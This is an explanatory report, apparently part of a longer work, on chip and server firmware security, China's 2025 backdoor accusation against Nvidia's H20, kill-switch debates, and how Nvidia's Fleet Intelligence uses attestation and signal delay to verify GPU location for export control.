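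People outside the companies responsible for the code found every flaw in the table. Super Micro and AMI may also find flaws themselves and fix them in routine updates without announcing who noticed them. Binarly and Eclypsium sell tools for detecting firmware flaws, so they benefit when customers are alarmed. But Super Micro confirmed Binarly's findings each time, and without Binarly it would probably have considered the matter closed in January 2025.

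Binarly could find and demonstrate a flaw, but only Super Micro could sign the fix. Super Micro's advisories also covered X11 boards, which date from about 2017, so the company was still maintaining some quite old machines. Owners need the vendor for fixes even if outsiders have to check them.

OpenBMC, a shared controller firmware, makes that checking easier because anyone can read its source code and propose corrections without reverse-engineering the compiled program. But open code can still be unsafe: in September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let an attacker bypass the login or gain extra privileges. Super Micro uses OpenBMC in its newest servers, and other makers use it too, so one flaw can affect several brands, much as AMI's did.

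Owners of open-source firmware can also remain dependent on the vendor. If a board accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, the owner can fix a fault in the published code but cannot install the fix. The owner would need a board that accepts their own key. That would remove the dependence on the vendor, but anyone who stole the key could also install firmware, and a small company may guard its key less carefully than Super Micro does.

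Caliptra, announced by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in 2022, is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors and GPUs to check firmware at start-up. Because the design is public, outsiders can examine how the chip verifies its first code and records what it has loaded. It also lets owners add their signature to the vendor's, so they can refuse firmware they haven't approved. Caliptra can't guarantee that later stages check one another, which is where Super Micro's root of trust fell short, and firmware with valid signatures can still have faults.

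Many vendors won't publish their source code, so buyers can't inspect it. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, started a programme in which approved security firms review a vendor's code in confidence and publish a short report with the hash of the version they examined. A buyer can compare that hash with the hash of its own copy, and doesn't have to take the vendor's word that a review took place.

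A firmware audit applies to only one version. Super Micro published BMC advisories in September, October and November 2025 and in January 2026, so an audit done at the start of that period would soon have covered a version that careful owners should have replaced. A useful audit programme has to review updates, including fixes, as they come out. An auditor who checked only whether Super Micro signed its firmware would have passed it throughout 2025, because the fault was in how the BMC used the signature.

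Smaller buyers depend on others for most of their firmware security. CoreWeave can pay a red team to attack its servers, but a university with 20 servers probably can't. It can still insist on published audits when it buys servers, keep the controllers off the internet and install updates promptly.

All of these methods examine firmware or published designs. A buyer who has read all of Caliptra's design still can't tell by looking at a finished chip whether the factory built exactly that circuit, or whether the chip's designer added something else beside it.

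## China's backdoor accusation against the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers.

Nvidia developed the H20 in late 2023 to comply with the US export rules of that October. 德正 (2025), writing for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service, puts its performance at 15% to 30% of the H100's and its share of Nvidia's revenue in China at 80%. The lower percentage agrees with the regulatory measure. The H20 performs up to 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so

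TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 15% of the H100's and just under 2,400, where another band of US controls begins. But TPP doesn't measure memory, and the H20 has more memory than the original H100 and reads it faster, which makes it quite good at running trained models.

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. The summons came about two weeks later.

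### What the regulator said

According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the CAC said that "serious security issues with Nvidia's computing chips have been exposed". It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and location functions in exported chips, a reference to the Chip Security Act bill. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down chips were "mature". The CAC told Nvidia to explain the H20's backdoor risks and submit supporting documents.

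The CAC did not say outright that anyone had found these functions in an H20, and a technology can be mature without being in a particular product. The English versions differ in how strong a claim they report. Xinhua, published by China Daily (2025), says only that Nvidia's chips "have been alleged to pose serious security risks". Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) has the strongest version, reporting that the regulator asserted a backdoor vulnerability because the technologies were built into the H20.

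The CAC's announcement contained no technical evidence. It identified no firmware version and described no test or suspicious network traffic. Global Relay's *China raises concerns over “serious security issues” with Nvidia chips* reports that technology experts were sceptical.

The claim that the H20 can be tracked is more plausible than the claim that it can be shut down remotely. *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips* (Thubron) reports that some experts think much of the technology needed for tracking is already in the chips. That technology need not be sinister. A chip that can sign a message with its own key can prove its identity to a distant computer, and the time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Remote shutdown would need an additional mechanism, and the regulator offered no evidence that the H20 had one. *'Kill switch'* (Sharma, 2026),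 an Indian newspaper column from November 2026, noted that there was still no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting that it had disabled customers' chips over an export violation. This doesn't rule out a kill switch, because one could exist without ever having been used.

Chinese officials had reasons to ask about backdoors even without a technical finding. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that the White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, recommended exploring location verification on advanced chips. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had also warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips that let them control devices by sending particular signals.

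Under Chinese law a summons is not usually a penalty, and the fines that might have followed were trivial for Nvidia, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and ruled seven weeks later that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and private companies became wary of buying them.

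### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. A spokesperson said in a statement that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (quoted in Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, wanted "convincing security proofs", according to Notebookcheck.

The following week Nvidia published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber. It was partly a reply to some politicians and commentators in Washington who wanted the same controls that Beijing feared.

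Reber objects to a single point of failure on the principle of "defense in depth", which means layering protections so that no one fault exposes the whole system. A kill switch in the silicon would bypass those layers, and if someone found a flaw in it, Nvidia couldn't remove the circuit with an update. Supporters of such controls compared them to the features for locating or erasing a lost phone. Nvidia replies that those features are optional software under the user's control, whereas a hardwired switch would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

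The distinction is a good one, though Nvidia already has something close to a single point of failure. Its GPUs accept firmware signed with Nvidia's key, so someone who stole that key could write an update that disabled them. Owners would still have to install the update, and careful owners would test it on a few machines first, which they couldn't do with a hardwired switch that worked remotely.

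Nvidia's appeal to user control has also weakened since 2025. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that the company will require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool. The tool isn't a backdoor, because the customers will know about it, but they can't choose whether to use it.

Reber also wrote that good product security includes "independent validation", but he did not name any laboratory that had validated the H20. Later in August, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had made it very clear to China that the chip had no backdoor.

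### Backdoors, kill switches and ordinary controls

Both sides used "backdoor" loosely. Someone outside a data centre can learn about a chip or affect it through several mechanisms, which give the chip's owner very different amounts of control.

| Mechanism | Who controls it | Does the user know? | Can the user refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Whoever built it, or anyone who finds it | No | No, though isolating the machine may block it |
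| Kill switch | The vendor, a government or another outsider | Perhaps | Not if it is fixed in hardware |
| Telemetry | Whoever collects the data, often the owner | Usually | Usually, unless a contract requires it |
| Licence check | The software's seller | Yes, from the terms of sale | Only by giving up the software |
| Update channel | The vendor writes and signs; the owner normally installs | Usually | Yes, but the owner then misses fixes |

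Telemetry can't stop a chip by itself. Sharma calls shutting down a chip telemetry's "superpower", but later explains that the data are only an input to another mechanism, which determines whether to act. One such mechanism automatically turns off an overheating processor. It works locally, so nobody outside the building controls it.

A licence check can come much closer to a kill switch. For example, Nvidia's software for dividing a GPU among several virtual machines reduces performance if it can't obtain a licence. Nvidia documents this, and customers can run the licence server on their own premises. If a chip needed a licence for all its work, and only the vendor could grant it, the licence check would be a kill switch.

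An owner can defeat a kill switch that waits for a signal by disconnecting the server from the internet. But if the switch stops the chip unless someone regularly renews its permission to run, disconnecting the server causes the shutdown, because the renewals can no longer arrive.

The update channel is the hardest of these to assess, because an update could add any of the others. If an H20 has no kill switch today, a later firmware update could add one, and Nvidia's August 2025 denial would still have been true when the company made it.

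### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example, the Clipper chip, was designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own secret key. Two US government agencies would each hold half of the key, and investigators with legal authority could request both halves to listen to calls.

Before an encrypted conversation, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the chip's serial number, the key for that conversation (encrypted with the chip's own key) and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from other data to check that the block is valid. The chip at the other end refused to decrypt the conversation if the checksum was wrong. This check was meant to stop people from using the encryption while withholding the information investigators needed.

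In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the checksum was too short. A random block passes with probability

1 ÷ 2¹⁶ = 1 ÷ 65,536

so a user could keep trying random blocks until the chip accepted one. On Blaze's equipment this took about 42 minutes on average. That is a long wait before a telephone call but not before sending a file. The recipient could decrypt the message as usual, while an investigator who opened the block would find a useless number in place of the key.

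Nvidia's post describes the flaws as allowing "malicious parties to tamper with the software", which is vaguer and more alarming than Blaze's result. His method let users keep the strong encryption while blocking government access, and it did not let outsiders listen to anyone.

The main danger from outsiders was theft of the stored keys, since a thief with both halves of a key could have decrypted a target's calls. In 1997 Blaze and ten other specialists warned that any system of this kind creates valuable new targets for attackers. The wiretapping of Vodafone Greece's network would have been a stronger precedent for Nvidia to choose. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders listened to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's, by using wiretapping functions that were in the company's telephone switches for lawful police use.

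A narrow, publicly disclosed location check would be less dangerous than either, because an attacker would gain less from it. Clipper's stored keys could decrypt private conversations. A location check that only returns a signed reply would reveal the chip's identity and approximate location, without giving an attacker access to the owner's data or the power to stop the machine. Disclosure isn't the important difference, since the US government also announced Clipper openly. Some owners would still object to a location check, since the location of a military data centre may be secret.

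Blaze's finding is a closer parallel for advocates of location checks. The users with the strongest reasons to escape Clipper were the most likely to take the trouble to forge a block. Smugglers would have similar reasons to fake a chip's location, so a badly designed check might burden honest owners and miss the smuggled ones.

Nvidia's analogy is much stronger if a failed location check disables the chip. A false alarm or forged reply could then stop an honest customer's work, and attackers would have a reason to target the mechanism. Foreign buyers may reasonably fear that a government that requires location checks will later require shutdowns too.

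### Can anyone prove there is no backdoor?

The People's Daily's demand for proof was hard to meet because no set of tests can try everything that might open a backdoor. One demonstration is enough to show that a backdoor exists, but showing that there is none is much harder. If a hidden circuit responded only to one particular 128-bit number, a tester trying a trillion numbers every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

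An examiner who has the source code can look for the hidden instruction without guessing the trigger. The examiner then has to compile the code and show that the result matches what is on the chip, because a vendor could supply clean code for review and install something else. Nvidia has published the source of part of its Linux driver since 2022, but it supplies the firmware for the GPU's own control processor only in compiled form. Source review also can't find a circuit that the code doesn't reference.

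Finding such a circuit requires hardware inspection. A laboratory grinds down a sample chip layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope and compares the images with the design. In 2023 researchers in Bochum, Germany, reported that they had tested this method on four chips and found 37 of 40 deliberate differences between the chips and the design files. All four chips were made with older manufacturing processes, with much larger features than those on a current Nvidia GPU, and the three differences they missed were in the most modern of the four.

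Inspection of this kind destroys the sample, so the owner has to assume the remaining chips are identical. More importantly, comparing a chip with its design can reveal something the factory added, but not a backdoor Nvidia put in, because that would be in the design too. To find one, the examiner would have to understand what tens of billions of transistors are for.

Network isolation limits what a backdoor could do. A data-centre GPU has no radio or internet connection of its own, so its messages have to go through the server. If the owner blocks outside connections and records all the traffic, the chip can't report its location to Nvidia or receive an order to stop. The Ministry of State Security's advice in July 2025 included monitoring for abnormal traffic. Isolation doesn't help against a hidden timer or a trigger in data that someone brings in by hand. It also suits a weapons laboratory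 much better than a cloud company, whose customers have to connect from outside.

An independent laboratory could combine these methods and spare each buyer the work. Britain tried this with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, after concerns like those China now has about Nvidia. From 2010, vetted staff at a centre in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and British officials oversaw, examined the company's equipment and source code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, because the reviewers had found serious engineering faults and could not be sure that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. British officials did not attribute the faults to Chinese state interference.

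A Chinese laboratory reviewing Nvidia's chips would also have trouble getting access to the designs. Nvidia would be reluctant to show them to a country that is trying to build competing chips, and US export controls could forbid it. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American laboratory, but both sides might accept a reviewer from a third country.

These methods can support a more limited claim, such as that a particular firmware version on an isolated network sent nothing out during six months of heavy use. That may be enough for a bank, but probably not for an army. China could have done much of this work without Nvidia's help, because its companies had been running H20s since 2024. If its engineers had recorded a chip responding to an outside command, publishing the recording would have badly damaged Nvidia's denial. The regulator's accusation included nothing like that, which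 is mild evidence against a backdoor, but intelligence agencies often keep such discoveries secret.

### What China told buyers to do

Chinese authorities began discouraging purchases without waiting for proof. The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reported that on 10 August 2025 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, and said consumers could choose not to buy it. Two days later Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that companies had received notices advising against the H20. People familiar with the notices said they advised most strongly against using it for government and national security work, where a real backdoor would do the most harm.

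Later instructions fit the security explanation less well. In September the CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip, and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The CAC's public accusation had named the H20, not this chip. The Financial Times first reported that the order covered "all" Nvidia AI chips and then removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

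In November 2025 the government restricted foreign AI chips in general, not just Nvidia's. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. A backdoor would be just as dangerous in a data centre that was 90% complete, so officials were evidently also considering cost.

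China had strong commercial reasons for all this. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) describes the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon as starting to catch up with Nvidia, and every cancelled Nvidia order was a possible sale for them. American officials had also given China reason to distrust the H20. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism rose sharply after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly played down the chip's quality and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China.

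The security claim may have been sincere. Fear of an American kill switch and a desire to help Huawei are both reasons for a government to want domestic chips, and Chinese officials could easily have had both. A commercial motive is not evidence for or against a backdoor in the H20.

The restrictions were also uneven. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists reported curbs on Nvidia's H200 in January 2026 and on a gaming chip that May. But NDTV Profit's *China May Let Alibaba Buy Nvidia's RTX Chips, Information Says* reports that in September the industry ministry asked some companies how many of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 workstation chips they wanted and what they would use them for, and told some that it intended to approve the purchases. By October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the chips, worth over $35 billion at list price, according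 to The Standard's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia warned that it could not fill all the orders.

Beijing probably considers the risk of a backdoor tolerable in Nvidia chips that run a chatbot, but not in those used by a ministry. If it thought every chip contained a usable kill switch, allowing millions of them into the country would be reckless. The companies buying the chips seem to worry much more about running short of them than about backdoors.

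### Fear of being cut off

Countries friendly to the United States also worry about depending on American suppliers. Sharma, writing in India, presents hardware kill switches as a threat to national sovereignty. The best-known recent example of this dependence in Europe involved an email account rather than hardware.

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred Americans from providing services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court as a whole, and it has not accepted responsibility for the disconnection. In October the court confirmed that it would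 replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government.

Khan was cut off from his email without a hidden switch, because the supplier was subject to American law and the service depended on an account. A European ministry that owns its GPUs is better protected, because the GPUs would keep working if Nvidia closed the ministry's account. The ministry could lose access in an afternoon if it rented the same GPUs from an American cloud company.

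## Fleet Intelligence and remote checks of identity and location

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reports which GPUs a customer has and where they are. A year earlier, Nvidia had presented the same software as an optional maintenance aid.

### From an option to a requirement

The software became public in December 2025. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia had been demonstrating it privately for months and that it could indicate which country a chip was in. In its own blog post that week, Nvidia described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for spotting overheating, power spikes and failing parts, and did not mention smuggling. It also repeated that its GPUs have no tracking hardware,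 kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia had good reason to stress maintenance, because the Chinese summons had come four months earlier.

Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, free to data-centre GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants. The American cloud company Lambda and the data-centre operator IREN had tried it before then.

Nvidia's November announcement came a day before Jensen Huang's closed interview with House members. According to the company's release, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that Bloomberg's reporters saw the package as a shift from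 the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By comparison, Megaspeed and its affiliates alone imported about 136,000 chips. Nvidia's figure also doesn't show how many of the monitored GPUs are in countries with a smuggling problem, or whether the tool has ever found a diverted chip.

Much of the requirement is still vague. TecnoAndroid (2026), an Italian technology site, reports that Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain how it would check locations during audits. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, the company also did not disclose any enforcement procedures or penalties. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to a neocloud that refuses to comply, but many neoclouds buy from server makers, so Nvidia would have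 to get those companies to stop selling to it too. Nvidia's private no-sale list had the same weakness with Megaspeed.

The requirement also seems not to cover many buyers that aren't neoclouds, such as universities and telecoms companies that run their own chips, or freight companies like the one that allegedly paid for the servers in the Lui case.

Honest resellers will probably cooperate with Fleet Intelligence if it helps them to get chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. He worried about another layer of compliance for customers who had already passed screening, but said that if promising to use the tool would help win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it".

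### What runs on the server

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. According to Nvidia's technical post of May 2026, the agent collects telemetry on the GPUs, the server and the network links, including temperature, power, memory errors and how busy each chip is. It sends these readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer's staff can view their whole fleet on a web page, grouped by data centre, and receive an alert when something looks wrong.

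The agent is read-only, so it doesn't change anything on the server. Customers can see what it collects because Nvidia has published its source code, and they can have it write sample output to a local file before letting it send anything out. But they can't inspect what Nvidia does with the data once it reaches the cloud service.

Nvidia says it will gather fault data from all its customers and use them to predict failures. For an ordinary user, this is the most useful kind of vendor support. A fault that a company with 500 chips sees once a year would occur about 200 times a year among 100,000 chips, often enough for Nvidia to work out the cause. Owners in Shenzhen without vendor support have no fault data on that scale.

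Ordinary telemetry is weak evidence for an export inspector. The agent runs on a machine the customer controls, and its source code is public, so a dishonest customer could write a version that reports a thousand healthy GPUs where there are none. The tool needs evidence that the customer can't fake.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation provides this evidence about a chip's identity and firmware. It relies on a root of trust in the chip and on the same kind of digital signature that server makers use for firmware, except that here the chip itself does the signing. The general procedure has six steps:

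1. During manufacture, the maker fixes a private key in the chip, where ordinary software can't read it. Every chip has a different key.
2. The maker issues a certificate, a signed file that links the matching public key to one genuine chip.
3. The verifier (whoever is carrying out the check) sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge.
4. The chip computes hashes of its firmware and settings, which engineers call measurements. It puts them in a report together with the challenge and signs the report with its private key.
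5. The verifier uses the maker's public key to check the certificate, and the chip's public key to check the report. It also confirms that the report contains the challenge it has just sent.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of firmware that the maker has approved.

Without the challenge, an owner could record one good report in Singapore, ship the chip to China and send in the recording every day. If challenges are 256 bits long, the next one has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching the one in a particular recording.

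In Fleet Intelligence, the agent collects the signed report and sends it to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The reference values come from files that Nvidia generates when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware. These checks run daily or whenever the customer asks. Nvidia's post doesn't mention the challenge. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early detailed proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, treats the exchange of challenge and response as central.

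The replicas in the Super Micro case could not have passed this test, because using a hair dryer to move a sticker onto a replica does not transfer the private key.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20, but offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Many of the chips in the smuggling cases are Hoppers, and for those an auditor who relies on the tool gets only telemetry, which the customer could falsify. In December 2025 an Nvidia official told Reuters that Blackwell has more security features for attestation and that the company was examining options for the earlier generations.

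The GPU's signed report describes the GPU's own firmware, so all eight GPUs in a server could pass even if an intruder had altered the server's management controller. A pass also doesn't show where the GPU is. A server in Singapore could forward the challenge over the internet to a GPU in Shenzhen and return that GPU's genuine report. However, forwarding adds a delay that the verifier can measure.

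### Distance from delay

The usual ways of locating a device work badly for AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. GPS is also easy to fake, and IAPS puts the cost at as little as $200. IP addresses are unreliable too, because an owner can route traffic through another country.

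Delay-based location relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. Internet signals travel at about two-thirds of that speed, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, because light moves more slowly through optical fibre. This works out to about 200 km per millisecond.

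Suppose that a trusted "landmark" server in Singapore sends a challenge to a chip and receives the signed reply 2 ms later. The signal had to go out and come back, so

distance ≤ speed × time ÷ 2 = 200 × 2 ÷ 2 = 200 km

Shenzhen is some 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would need at least

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 ms

so the chip cannot be in Shenzhen.

A careful verifier repeats the calculation with the speed of light in a vacuum, because microwave and satellite links carry signals at nearly that speed. The conclusion is the same, since the 2 ms reply then puts the chip within 300 km and a reply from Shenzhen would need at least 17 ms.

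| Round trip to Singapore | Farthest the chip can be, by fibre | Farthest, at vacuum speed | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than ordinary fibre |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km | Yes |

Owners can't cheat by slowing the reply down. The measured time is the travel time plus every other delay, from busy routers, indirect cables, the chip's own computation or deliberate waiting:

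measured time = 2 × distance ÷ speed + other delays

None of the other delays can be negative, and increasing them lengthens the measured time, which can make the chip seem farther away but not nearer. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls a round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. A fast reply proves that the chip is close to the server, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip may be in China or in the next building behind a bad connection.

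The check therefore works only if the owner must reply quickly and a slow reply counts as a failure to prove the location. If the landmark starts and times the exchange, the owner can't alter the result by changing their own machine's clock.

To fake a fast reply, a smuggler would have to guess the random number and send the reply before the challenge arrived, or have a device near the landmark that can sign with the chip's key. The signature and the timing have to come from the same exchange, because a signed report with no timing could come from anywhere, and any cheap computer in Singapore could send a fast unsigned reply.

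### How precise the check can be

The limit above is deliberately generous. Real cables take detours and routers add delays, so a chip that replies in 2 ms is probably much closer than 200 km. Using typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit would give a smaller circle, but a smuggler could then make a chip seem closer than it is by leasing dark fibre, private cable with no other traffic on it, which IAPS says is consistently faster than the public internet. Dark fibre can't beat the physical limit, so only an estimate based on that limit is safe against a smuggler who can afford to lease it.

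The chip also needs time to compute and sign its report. If this took 10 ms, a chip next to the landmark would appear to be up to 1,000 km away. The verifier could safely subtract only the shortest time in which that model of chip can sign. If it subtracted 10 ms and a smuggler found a way to sign in 5 ms, the smuggler could hide the chip up to 500 km farther away than the check suggested.

IAPS considers it much easier to prove that a chip is not in a restricted country than to find its exact location, for which it expects a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 km. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is about 1,950 km away, so a reply received in Singapore within 13 ms rules out the Chinese mainland, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

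Nearby countries are harder to tell apart. The 200 km circle around Singapore includes the data centres of Johor in Malaysia and several Indonesian islands, so an auditor can't tell from a 2 ms reply whether the owner has moved a server across the strait. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 ms to exclude China, or within about 0.9 ms if the signal could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

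Using more landmarks can narrow down a chip's location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how a verifier can combine replies from several landmarks. Each reply puts the chip inside a circle, and the chip has to be where all the circles overlap. The benefit depends on how close the nearest landmarks are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* located a B200 to within 79 km in a region with many landmarks, but an older V100 only to within 298 km because its nearest reliable landmark was farther away.

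IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That seems plausible for a modest network of servers, but it presumably doesn't cover many investigators to follow up on suspicious results. The chips are probably ready too. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s, so Hopper's exclusion from attestation in Fleet Intelligence doesn't necessarily rule out a delay check on those chips. However, a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't test the method against an owner who wants to cheat. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates the method as highly effective and not invasive, but this rating is a judgement, since the paper also classes the method as new to export control.

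### Which method Nvidia uses

Nvidia has not said whether Fleet Intelligence follows this design. In December 2025 an Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would use the delay in communicating with the company's servers to give a sense of the chip's location, about as well as other internet services can. This sounds more like an estimate based on typical network speeds than a strict limit on the chip's distance. Nvidia's technical post of May 2026 doesn't describe any location method. It mentions only "compute zones", which are groups of servers the customer has enrolled at the same site. A site name typed in by the customer is no stronger evidence of location than a customer's declaration.

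The most important missing detail is whether the GPU signs the timed reply. If only the agent answers, Nvidia would learn where the agent is running. An honest customer would probably run it beside the GPUs, but a dishonest one could run it in Singapore and keep the GPUs in Shenzhen. Nvidia could settle the question by publishing the protocol. This wouldn't help smugglers much, because if the GPU signs the reply, the check's security depends on the chip's key and the speed of light.

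### Chips that don't answer

A chip can respond to a remote check only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald list shipping and storage as the main gap in delay-based checks, and Megaspeed's unopened boxes are an example.

A smuggler won't install the agent, so the tool can catch diversion only when a chip that should be reporting isn't. This requires a list of which chips each customer is supposed to have. Nvidia would have to get the serial numbers and customers' names from companies farther down the supply chain. IAPS suggests a central register of chips for this purpose.

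Chips may also stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as a lost connection, a hardware failure or a row of servers being turned off for work on the cooling. If an auditor accepts that 3% of a customer's chips may be away for repair at any time, a customer with 10,000 chips can lose 300 without arousing suspicion. The auditor could ask to see the broken ones. Avellar and Grunewald similarly propose that an exporter or auditor pick chips at random and tell the customer to send them back at short notice. This would also test boxed and broken chips, though few customers would want to take apart a working server to prove that they still owned the chips.

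The check is more useful before a large order than after it. A neocloud that wants another 5,000 chips could be required to show first that its previous 5,000 are responding from the right location. In the Super Micro case, a daily check might have revealed the gap within days of the planned installation, while Company-1 was still ordering.

Some owners have a legitimate reason not to answer location checks. A bank or ministry that follows the usual advice on backdoors will block its servers' outside connections, which also blocks the check. It could let signed replies through a narrow, monitored gateway, but this adds delay and gives security staff another connection to secure.

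### Tenants and stolen keys

Even a perfect location check would not identify who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents a GPU in Malaysia, the check would correctly show that the GPU is in Malaysia. Telemetry shows how busy the chip is, which may suggest that someone is training a large model, but it does not identify them. The US government's 2026 rule on remote access addresses this problem through licences.

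The scheme also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Researchers showed in 2025 that people with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys from some processors, and owners of smuggled chips have that access. If someone extracted the key from a GPU in Shenzhen, a computer in Singapore could use it to impersonate the GPU and respond fast enough to pass the location check.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by small physical differences between chips instead of a stored key. They report up to 100% accuracy in re-identifying GPUs, but only in small-scale tests. A method that works on a few dozen chips may confuse some among a million. For now, stealing keys one chip at a time is probably too much work for most smugglers, though perhaps not for a state.

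### Who verifies Nvidia?

Nvidia makes the chips, issues their certificates, approves the firmware, sets the reference values for correct measurements and runs the service that compares each chip's measurements with them. These are reasonable roles for the maker, but together they mean that passing attestation establishes only that a chip is in a state Nvidia approves of. If Nvidia had put a backdoor in its firmware, willingly or under orders, the reference values would include it and every affected GPU would pass. Attestation protects an owner from tampering by a reseller or a repair shop, but it can't show whether Nvidia itself installed a backdoor, which is what China asked about the H20.

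The arrangement also gives Nvidia new information about its customers. Daily figures on how busy a neocloud's GPUs are would show whether its business was doing well, and Nvidia both sells to all of that company's competitors and rents out GPUs itself through DGX Cloud. Nvidia says the fault data it gathers across customers are anonymous. This is reassuring for a firm with 50 servers in Texas, but the owner of a cluster of 20,000 Blackwells in a small country could still be identified, because there are only a few possible owners.

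Governments could also want the data. The US Commerce Department has already asked Nvidia for its sales records on Megaspeed, and next time it could ask for the location and workload of every chip a customer has. The customer might never find out, since the records would be on Nvidia's servers. TecnoAndroid notes that the November announcement left open questions for European cloud companies about telemetry transfers and the documents they will need for audits. In December 2025 Nvidia described the telemetry as "customer managed and customizable", but the mandatory version presumably allows less choice, since a customer who could switch off everything would defeat an audit.

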